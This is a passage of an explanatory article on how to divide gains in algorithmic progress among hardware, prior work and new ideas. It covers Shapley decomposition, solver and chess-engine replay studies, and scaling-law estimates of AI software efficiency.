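# How much of algorithmic progress comes from compute, prior work and new ideas

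## What is being measured, and how a gain is divided

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods that computers follow, as opposed to the machines that run them. Examples include a sorting routine that takes fewer steps and a training recipe that produces an equally good language model with less computation. This progress is hard to measure because machines get faster over the same years and most new programs contain a lot of old code. Researchers in computing and economics have developed several ways to divide an improvement among its sources, and AI forecasters now rely heavily on them.

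Suppose a new program runs 100 times faster than the one it replaces. It runs on a newer machine, and its programmer took most of the code from a public library and added one trick that nobody had tried on this task. How much of the speedup came from the machine, how much from the library and how much from the trick?

The 100 is a *measured gain*, the ratio by which a new method beats an old one on a fixed goal. Here the goal is to produce the same output, and the gain is the old method's running time divided by the new one's. For AI models, the goal is usually to reach a given test score and the gain is measured in training computation, so a recipe that reaches the same score with half the computation has a gain of 2.

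The share of a gain credited to hardware or algorithms depends on the performance goal chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that an old method can reach an easy goal with a bit more computation, which makes hardware look more important, but might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard goal, which makes the algorithm look more important. They reworked a well-known estimate of progress in image recognition and found that the estimated pace could change by about a factor of ten depending on the goal.

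### What "compute" refers to

Hardware speed, the number of operations a machine performs per second, is what changed when the program moved to a newer computer. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model. For language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A faster chip shortens the training run but doesn't change this total.

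*Search compute* is the compute used to look for an improvement, including all the experiments that fail. It can be much larger than the compute used for the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. AI agents now add to this spending, and Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run them.

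The measured gain includes none of that spending. If the programmer tried ten thousand variants overnight before finding the trick, the stopwatch still reads 100. Anyone who copies the trick skips the search. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the result for a fraction of the cost.

Researchers often express an algorithm's contribution in units of compute. If a new recipe matches the old one's performance with a third of the training compute, its *efficiency gain* is three. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Anson Ho uses this definition in the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), though he prefers the phrase "software progress" because better training data also raises efficiency.

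The usual count of compute is slightly incomplete. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of the compute that had gone into training it. The count leaves out the compute someone else had already used to train the larger model, so its contribution is credited to a better method.

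### Old ideas and new ones

*Prior work* means the methods, code and results that existed before the improvement and were available to its maker. A *new idea* is whatever else the improvement needed. The library counts as prior work and the trick counts as new, or at least new to this job.

Access is the part of that definition that is hard to pin down. Suppose a firm has kept a technique unpublished for three years. The technique is prior work for the firm's own engineers, a new idea for an outsider who works it out alone, and shared knowledge for the field only once it is published. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divided the performance of 809 language models among training compute, methods shared across the field, advantages peculiar to one developer, and a remainder specific to each model. None of these categories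 measures invention directly, because a developer's advantage may consist of good datasets and careful engineering, and the remainder includes everything the other categories miss.

An idea is new only relative to a stated body of knowledge, such as one company's code, one discipline's journals or everything in print. A technique that statisticians have used for thirty years can still be new to database engineers. It therefore helps to record an idea's *provenance*, meaning whether its user imported it unchanged, adapted it or invented it. For an AI agent, the body of knowledge must include the text it trained on.

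The choice of baseline can create the appearance of steady innovation where there is none. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, considered a series of ever larger Transformers, the network design behind today's language models. All had the same modification, a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each token. The researchers project that the efficiency gain of these models over the LSTM, an older design, grows by about 63% a year. The same models' gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2× throughout those years.

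### Why the comparison uses logarithms

Suppose for now that the three sources in the opening case don't affect one another. The new machine makes any program 5 times faster, the library code makes the program 4 times faster on any machine, and the trick makes it another 5 times faster. Together they give a speedup of 5 × 4 × 5 = 100.

Dividing the credit by minutes saved gives an improvement more credit the earlier it is made. A job that took 100 minutes takes 20 on the new machine, then 5 with the library code, then 1 with the trick. The machine and the trick each make the job five times faster, but the machine saves 80 minutes and the trick saves 4, because the job took only 5 minutes by the time the trick was added.

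Logarithms fix this, because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, the machine contributes 0.70, the library 0.60 and the trick 0.70, which sum to 2.00, the logarithm of 100. The *log shares* are 35%, 30% and 35%, and any other base would give the same percentages. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this arithmetic to credit the Transformer with about 20% of nine years of algorithmic gains. The Transformer contributed a gain of roughly 7×, and all algorithms together contributed roughly 22,000×.

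### When the order of counting matters

Real sources do affect one another, and then logarithms are not enough. Treat the library code and the trick together as "the algorithm", and suppose that timing every combination gives these results:

- the old program on the new machine runs 10 times faster;
- the new program on the old machine runs 2 times faster;
- the new program on the new machine runs 100 times faster.

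This could happen if the new program splits its work into thousands of pieces that the new machine can run all at once but the old machine must run one by one. Multiplying the separate gains gives only 20. The remaining factor of 5 appears only when the new program runs on the new machine.

The division of the gain depends on which change we count first. If we count the machine first, it contributes log 10 = 1.0, leaving 1.0 for the algorithm. If we count the algorithm first, it contributes log 2 = 0.3, leaving 1.7 for the machine. The machine's share is therefore 50% or 85%, and the timings give us no basis for choosing between the two orders.

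The *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group of players produces together, averages each source's contribution over every order in which the sources can be added. The machine's share is (1.0 + 1.7) / 2 = 1.35 out of 2.0, or about 68%, and the algorithm's is 0.65. Each share equals the gain from that source alone plus half of the interaction (log 5 = 0.70).

For n sources the rule is:

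> credit to source j = sum over all sets S of other sources of [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with j) − f(S)]

Here f(S) is the log gain with only the sources in S in place, and k is the number of sources in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this rule has together. The credits add up to the whole. Listing the sources in a different order doesn't change the credits. A source that never changes the outcome gets zero. The credits are linear in the outcome, so doubling the outcome doubles each of them.

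Engineers can also use the method on hardware. *Concorde* (2025), a study of processor performance, applies it to a chip slowed by caches and a load queue that are both too small, and attributes slightly more of the slowdown to the caches.

The opening case had three sources, so split the algorithm again. Say the library code accounts for the whole 2× on the old machine, and the trick does nothing unless both the library and the new machine are present, in which case it adds a factor of 5. There are now six orders:

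| Order of counting | Machine | Library | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, library, trick | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Machine, trick, library | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Library, machine, trick | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Library, trick, machine | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Trick, machine, library | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trick, library, machine | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average (rounded) | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Historical order usually puts the trick last and gives it 0.70, over a third of the total, while the Shapley value gives it about 12%. The machine's credit has fallen from 1.35 to 1.23 only because the list of sources has grown longer, since the machine itself has not changed. Guillermo Owen's extension of the Shapley value, which Audoly and colleagues recommend for inputs that move together, keeps the library and the trick in one group and restores the machine's credit to 1.35. Under either rule, a share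 means little unless the list of sources is given with it.

Interactions this large also occur in practice, though in AI training they often run in the opposite direction from the example. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements to small language models one at a time, and the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×. Combined, the same improvements gave only 7.9×. In base-10 logarithms, the improvements would be credited with a total of 1.34 when the actual gain was 0.90.

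Patel and Han (2026), in Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired yearly training recipes with yearly text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data alone gave 12.0× and better recipes alone 3.7×, which multiply to 44×, but their joint figure of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15×. They nevertheless call the two sources mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Some of the gap between 44× and 15× may be noise, as their multipliers are uncertain. But sources can also look independent when gains are measured in test points and still overlap a good deal when gains are measured in compute.

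### What an average cannot settle

The Shapley value is a consistent rule for dividing an interaction, so two people with the same timings and the same list of sources will report the same split. That split does not establish a causal fact. Removing the new machine from the finished program reduces the gain from 100× to 2×, a loss of 50×, while removing the new algorithm reduces it from 100× to 10×, a loss of 10×. These losses are the causal effects, and their logarithms (1.7 and 1.0) sum to 2.7, more than the 2.0 available. Anyone who wants to know what would happen without the machine should use the 50× figure rather than the machine's 68% Shapley share.

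The rule also needs a value for every combination, including those nobody ever ran. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to historical results and used its predictions for the missing values, and Ho and colleagues did the same for language models. The answer then depends on the formula and on the outcome it predicts. Ho and colleagues attribute slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute to physical compute, but their Shapley analysis of prediction error gives scaling 60% to 95% of the credit.

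A harder problem is that the sources may have caused one another. Every entry in the table above assumes that the trick has already been found. Perhaps the programmer found it only because the new machine made ten thousand trials feasible. If so, the machine deserves some credit for the trick's existence, but no set of timings would show that. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) asks whether, historically, AI algorithms would have improved more slowly without the build-out of data centers. There is some reason to think they would have. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Researchers can discover this only by running the large experiment.

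### Why forecasters need the division

Each source of progress implies a different forecast. If most of the gain comes from compute, progress should slow when compute growth does, and Mertens and colleagues draw that conclusion for the most capable models. Epoch AI calculated in 2026 that OpenAI's data center capacity might grow about 2.5× a year through 2027, down from 3× a year in 2023–2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a proportional link, in which halving the growth rate of research and training compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon (the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time). Their result assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, which rules out runaway progress from software alone. If the gain comes mostly from prior work that nobody has yet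 applied, AI agents could speed up progress a great deal by trying it all, until little is left to try. Patel and Han relay a remark by Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could simply test. If the gain depends on new ideas, the forecast depends on whether agents can invent and how well many of them can work at once. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress* that even millions of virtual researchers may be held back by limits on dividing their work and recombining the results.

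## Running old programs on new machines to separate software from hardware

The most direct way to separate software from hardware is to run the old program again on a new machine. A *replay* runs programs from two dates on machines from both dates, using the same problems, and records the results in a two-by-two table with programs as rows and machines as columns. Comparing the columns gives the effect of the hardware, and comparing the rows gives the effect of the software. Any remaining difference is the interaction between the two.

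Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for SAT solvers, which take a logical formula and look for a choice of true and false values that makes it true. The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). The machines were a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III and a 2019 Xeon server. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. These are the average shares solved:

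| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The new machine alone adds 13.7 percentage points and the new solvers alone add 20.5, but together they add 69.2. About half of the gain therefore appears only when both are present. Splitting that half evenly, as the Shapley value does, gives software 55% of the total gain and hardware 45%. The researchers also counted the problems that at least one solver in a group could solve. That count rises from 87 with the old solvers on the old machine to 124 with either change alone and 198 with both, so the split is exactly even.

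The large interaction could arise even if new solvers make no better use of new machines, because the table counts solved problems rather than time. Suppose the new machine and the new software each independently make every problem ten times faster to solve. If few of the unsolved problems need less than ten times the time limit, but many need less than a hundred times, then either change alone lets a few more problems be solved, and both together let many more be solved.

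Results for individual solvers are better evidence that some software suits particular hardware. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems on the new machine (195) but only 77 on the old one, where Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation but suspected tuning for modern hardware. Among the old solvers, siege went from 37 problems to 93 on the new machine, while Grasp went from 73 to 76. A replay using only Grasp would therefore have shown almost no benefit from twenty years of hardware progress.

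The choice of old programs for a replay depends partly on luck. Siege's author had retired and its source code seems to be lost, although working binaries survive. The solver BerkMin was found in a backup but needed a system library that the researchers couldn't get working on modern Linux. They also ran everything under modern operating systems and compiled what they could with modern compilers, so even the tests of old programs on old machines involved some recent software.

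The test problems also need to suit both eras. Fichte and colleagues rejected one early collection because Glucose solved almost every problem in it in under a second, and they rejected recent competition problems because many were too big for the old machine. Their final set leaves out the problems on which progress may have been greatest. They excluded parallel solvers because the old hardware couldn't run them properly.

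### When the old program never finishes

Linear programming finds the best values for a set of quantities, such as the amount to ship along each route, when the goal and the limits are linear. In mixed-integer programming, some of the values must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. For *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues ran commercial solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the fastest solver from each era on each problem. The newer software was about 9 times faster on linear problems and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones.

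Running an unchanged solver from 2000 on both a Pentium III and a modern machine measures the hardware gain separately. Over 33 linear programming problems, the modern machine was 21 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times. A second test with a different algorithm gave a speedup of about 20 times. On a log scale, a 20-fold hardware speedup accounts for 58% of the total gain in linear programming and 43% in mixed-integer programming.

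One cell of this table is nearly empty because the modern solvers won't run on the old 32-bit machine. The total speedups of 180× and 1,000× come from multiplying the separate gains, which assumes that they don't interact. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) does the same with far larger numbers, multiplying a software gain of 780,000× since 1991 by a hardware gain of 570,000× since 1993 to get about 450 billion. At that ratio, a problem that took one second in 2015 would have taken about 14,000 years in the early 1990s, so nobody can run the old program on the old machine to check the product.

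Graphics processors make it harder to test every combination of old and new software and hardware. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors in 2020. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) compares a linear-programming solver written for graphics processors, running on an Nvidia H100, with conventional solvers running on an AMD desktop processor, so both the software and the hardware differ.

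More seriously, the 50× figure covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations of solvers could solve within 24 hours. In the 2017 benchmark set, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems even with a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those 149.

The measured speedup depends on how failures are counted. When a program doesn't solve a problem within the time limit, testers often record its running time as the limit, or as a multiple of the limit as a penalty. Koch and colleagues tried several such rules on the 2017 set. The last column below adds software's share of the total log speedup, assuming hardware contributes 20×.

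| Time limit | Penalty for a failure | Apparent software speedup | Software's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | none | 37× | 55% |
| 1 hour | 10 × limit | 226× | 64% |
| 24 hours | none | 335× | 66% |
| 1 hour | 100 × limit | 1,374× | 71% |
| 24 hours | 10 × limit | 1,647× | 71% |
| 24 hours | 100 × limit | 8,125× | 75% |

The apparent speedup varies by a factor of 220 on the same programs and problems. The log share varies much less, but still by 20 percentage points. Koch and colleagues report the 50× speedup and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

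The old solvers would not have solved many more problems with more computing time, since only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speedup since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, and scoring rules like these could account for much of that range.

Time limits can also make old software look faster than it is. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems on which commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The paper calls this estimate conservative, because the cap on search time understates how long the early solvers, which hit it most often, would have needed. The 50× speedup that Koch and colleagues found works out at 22% a year, or a doubling every three and a half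 years. The two studies cover different periods, and Koch and colleagues also excluded every problem that the old solvers couldn't finish.

### Chess engines at different speeds

Chess suits this method because programs can play each other, and the Elo scale converts their results into ratings. Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, slowed down a modern engine, Stockfish 8, by limiting how many positions it could search (*Measuring hardware overhang*, 2020). At the speed of a 1994 desktop computer, it still played at about 2850 Elo, Garry Kasparov's level. IBM's Deep Blue had needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke simulated the old machine rather than using one, and kept memory constant, which may overstate how well Stockfish would have played on real 1994 hardware.

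At its greatest, the software advantage was worth 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, and it shrank on even slower machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained why this dependence on hardware matters. Suppose a new engine can beat an old one using 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new machine's compute to catch up. The software gain is then 100× on the old hardware and 10,000× on the new. Christiano attributed the difference to software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to separate this adaptation from other software improvements to predict what more research would achieve.

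Hippke then tried the opposite pairing in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The 1990s engine Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, which showed that it was worse but not by how much. A match between closer engines made the gap measurable, with Stockfish 3, from 2013, needing about 32 times more compute to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021. Affordable processors became about 8 times faster between those releases, and that much extra compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo points.

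The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, so Hippke concluded that compute explains 30–50% of the progress. That is probably too high, because both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware and so measure only software progress. The 189 points from hardware should be added to each gap to get the total, which makes hardware's share 33% using the public list or 23% using Stockfish's tests. Measured in doublings of compute instead of rating points, the share is 38%, since hardware contributed three doublings and software the equivalent of five.

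Some of that software gain came from compute. A replay measures only the compute used during the game, but Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since version 12, and training that network also took compute. Christiano asked for experiments that left out learned heuristics and endgame tables if building them took more computation than the old engine's developers could have afforded.

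### An earlier survey of six fields

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied SAT, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. Replays of old programs on new machines mostly show a somewhat larger share for software, but few of her estimates come from replays. For chess and Go, she estimated how much a faster machine improves play and subtracted that from the overall trend. She calls the chess estimates very noisy.

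In Grace's SAT data, the measured rate of progress depends on the choice of problems. In competitions between 2007 and 2011, on similar hardware, the time needed to solve recurring industrial and handcrafted problems fell by 19% a year. It fell by 24% a year for problems that had taken over 100 seconds and by 9% for those that had taken under one second. A researcher who picked examples to illustrate fast progress listed a problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Grace advises giving more weight to competitions and to problems singled out before the progress happened.

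### Counting operations instead of running programs

A theoretical approach needs no surviving code. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, collected algorithms for 113 families of problems from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. For each family they compared the number of operations that successive algorithms need in the worst case:

> improvement = operations of the old algorithm at size n / operations of the new algorithm at size n

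To get a yearly rate over t years, they raise this ratio to the power 1/t and subtract 1.

Take a move from n² operations to n log n, with logarithms in base 2. The improvement is n / log n, so it grows with the size of the problem. For comparison, the computer scientist Jayson Lynch, quoted by the Computing Community Consortium (2024), puts the hardware gain over a 30-year span at 30,000×. If the algorithm improved over the same period, the split would be:

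| Problem size n | n² | n log n | Algorithm's gain | Algorithm's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 million | 10 thousand | 100× | 31% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000× | 51% |
| 1 billion | 1 quintillion | 30 billion | 33 million× | 63% |

Hardware is the main source of progress for someone sorting a thousand items, and the algorithm is for someone sorting a billion.

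Across algorithm families, progress was faster for larger problems. Algorithms improved faster than hardware in 18% of families at a problem size of one thousand, 30% at one million and 43% at one billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those sizes. Nearly half of the families showed little or no improvement at any size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one.

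Operation counts leave out constant factors, so an algorithm with a lower count might be slower in practice. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed fuller counts for 65% of the algorithm families and found nearly identical improvements. There are exceptions, such as the theoretically fastest matrix multiplication methods, whose constants are so large that the researchers knew of no implementations.

Worst-case analysis can still give a completely different result from rerunning old programs. Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential-time algorithm to another as no effective improvement. Modern SAT solvers still take exponential time in the worst case, so the gains that Fichte and colleagues measured would count as zero. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) recounts that the ellipsoid method for linear programming guarantees polynomial time but has never performed satisfactorily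 in practice. Researchers gave up that guarantee when they replaced it with the dual simplex algorithm, and they got astonishing results.

### Accepting an approximate answer

Sherry and Thompson consider only exact algorithms. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, extended the approach to algorithms that tolerate some error, covering 118 problems. Their yearly rate is

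> (operations of the best exact algorithm / operations of the best approximate algorithm)^(1/t) − 1

Here t counts the years from the problem's earliest algorithm onwards, and the approximate algorithm must stay within a chosen error.

Approximation brought significant theoretical speedups to only about a fifth of the problems, but some were enormous. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate algorithm can find a route through 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantee that it is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Approximation also raises the share of problems solvable in linear time, where the work grows in proportion to the size of the input, from 35% to 43%.

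Problem size matters less here than in the exact case. Li and colleagues tried sizes from one thousand to one billion and several error tolerances. They found no noticeable speedup for 85–90% of problems under any combination, but most of the rest had very large speedups.

These figures aren't strictly measured gains, because the goal has changed. A delivery firm that would always have accepted a slightly longer route can count the whole speedup as progress, but the speedup doesn't help a firm that needs the shortest route.

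### Old ideas inside new software

Every method in this section measures the software gain as a single total. Koch and colleagues say they couldn't break theirs down by feature because vendors don't disclose everything they add, the fastest solver differs from problem to problem, and the features overlap, so when one is switched off, the others often do part of its work.

Fichte and colleagues also tested SAT solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special programming tricks. On the 2019 machine, the solver using the older backtracking method solved 4 of the 200 problems, and the one with clause learning, which records the cause of each dead end, solved 98. Adding a preprocessor raised the backtracking solver's total to 45 but the clause-learning solver's only to 104. The improvement credited to the preprocessor therefore depends heavily on whether it is added before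 or after clause learning.

Even a clean measurement of clause learning would not show who invented it or when. Grasp, the oldest solver in the replay, already used it in 1996, and the 2019 solvers on the other team still relied on it. Chess engines also borrow ideas from other programs. Grace quotes Houdini's developer crediting two open-source programs for many of the ideas in Houdini, then the top-rated engine.

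The clearest case comes from commercial mixed-integer solvers. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reproduces a chart by Bob Bixby, who helped create two of these solvers. The chart shows an almost tenfold speedup from a single new version, a jump Bixby labels "Mining Theoretical Backlog". That version introduced cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers. It included a new implementation of one type, which Ralph Gomory had devised in the 1950s.

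## Estimating the split from the history of AI benchmarks

An old SAT solver can run on a new machine in minutes, but retraining dozens of old AI designs at modern scale would cost too much. Most attempts to divide AI progress among its sources therefore rely on published results. Researchers gather results for models of many dates and sizes, then fit a formula that predicts performance from training compute, data and a trend over calendar time. The trend measures the improvement that growth in compute and data doesn't explain, which researchers interpret as better algorithms.

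Economists have studied national output in much the same way since the 1950s. Robert Solow subtracted the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output and attributed the rest to technical change:

> productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

The remainder, known as the Solow residual, also includes the effects of better schooling, better management and errors in measuring capital. An AI residual also combines many effects, and it is harder to estimate. Solow could take his weights from the national accounts, whereas AI researchers usually have to estimate both the effect of compute and the effect of time from the same set of models.

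Erdil and Besiroglu brought this approach to AI in their 2022 study of computer vision. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months. Using a Shapley analysis, they attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data.

### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho and colleagues, including both of them, extended the method to language models in 2024. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. The fit used each model's test score, publication date, number of parameters and training text size, which were all available for about 231 of the models.

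Their starting point was the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers had published in 2022:

> L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A and B set the size of the extra loss from having a finite model and finite text, and the exponents α and β set how quickly that loss shrinks as N and D grow.

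Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective values that grow over time:

> N_eff = N × exp(g_N (Y − Y₀))
>
> D_eff = D × exp(g_D (Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. A later model thus behaves like a larger one trained on more text, even if N and D haven't changed. Substituting these into the scaling law gives the formula that the researchers fitted:

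> L = E + (A / N^α) × exp(−α g_N (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × exp(−β g_D (Y − Y₀))

The data determine the exponents α and β and the time coefficients α g_N and β g_D. Each growth rate, g_N or g_D, is therefore its time coefficient divided by its exponent. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at a rate of g_N + g_D when physical compute is fixed. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

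In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, the time coefficient for data was 0.036 and the exponent was 0.040, so g_D was 0.90. For parameters the figures were 0.004 and 0.068, so g_N was 0.06. The sum of 0.96 implies a halving time of just under nine months. Refitting on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months (a yearly gain of 2.7×), with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS later that year revised the median to 6.1 months (3.9× a year), with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the alternative formulas they had tried gave 7.5 months (3.0× a year), with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5.

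The 22,000× gain usually quoted from this study comes from compounding a halving time of 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023. The researchers never observed a gain of even 10,000× between actual models in their data. Compounding over nine years also magnifies the uncertainty, and the two ends of the March interval would imply total gains of about 190× and 17 million×. If physical compute grew a millionfold over the same years, as the researchers estimate, algorithms account for 42% of the log growth in effective compute at 22,000×, 27% at 190× and 55% at 17 million×.

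Their Shapley analysis divides a different quantity, the fall in predicted perplexity (the exponential of the loss), between pairs of landmark models. These are some of the published results:

| From | To | Larger models | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 48% | 21% | 32% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 50% | 26% | 24% |
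| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 (2021) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 (2021) | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Algorithms account for a smaller share in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think this is because developers scaled up faster, not because algorithms improved more slowly. When they let the estimated trend change at the start of 2018, algorithmic progress was slightly faster afterwards.

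The table has no column for better use of parameters because the fit attributed almost no progress to it. This probably doesn't tell us what kind of algorithm improved, because formulas that allow progress only in the use of data or only in the use of parameters predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred formula. Their mean squared errors were 0.0487 and 0.0493, against 0.0486 for the preferred formula. Formulas with no time trend did clearly worse, at 0.063 or more, so the histories do support some trend.

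### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what current models can do, and harder benchmarks tend to last only a year or two before the best models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

> score of model m on benchmark b = σ(s_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and s_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero.

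GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily, yet the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI maintains a live version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on moving the index to a Bayesian model.

To find the contribution of algorithms, the researchers wrote capability as

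> C = k ln F + q

where F is training compute, k is the capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and q is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k only within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. With that value, q rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A developer who wanted the same improvement from compute alone would need exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times as much, so the estimated efficiency gain is 6× a year.

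On these figures, software supplies 0.297 of the 0.55 units gained each year, or 54%. That is higher than the 42% implied by the 2024 study, but it covers later years and includes some *post-training*, the fine-tuning and reasoning practice that follow a model's main training run. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects other estimates of software's share. Epoch AI's website gave 35%, Anson Ho informally estimated about 50%, and Lifland estimated 55%. Lifland believes Ho went above the website's figure mainly to allow for post-training.

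### Compute and time rise together

Developers have adopted better algorithms and used more compute over the same years, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Suppose every developer used exactly four times as much compute each year and capability rose by 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.1, compute would explain 0.14 units and software 0.41, which implies an efficiency gain of 61× a year. With k at 0.3, compute would explain 0.42 units and software 0.13, for a gain of only 1.6× a year. Both values of k would fit the data perfectly. We can distinguish between them only by using data from models trained with unusually large or small amounts of compute for their date.

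Real budgets do vary, but the problem remains severe. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the yearly efficiency gain from their capability scores:

| Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| k from all models pooled | 2.7× |
| k from the LLaMA 2 family | 4× |
| k averaged over three families | 6× |
| k from the LLaMA 3.1 family | 20× |
| Compute and date fitted together | 20× |
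| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 2× to 400× |

The pooled estimate is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to all of them attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. Fitting compute and date together can correct for this in principle, but the two trends are so closely correlated that they are hard to separate. The family method avoids the problem by holding the recipe fixed. However, it relies on twelve models from one company, and its estimate rises from 4× to 20× if k drops from 0.20 to 0.12. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

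The models with unusual budgets may also be unusual in other ways. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 formula gives every developer the same algorithms in any given year. In reality some developers have better methods than others, and they can decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. For data alone, he writes the true relationship as

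> ln L = ln B − β ln D − c (Y − Y₀) − β ε

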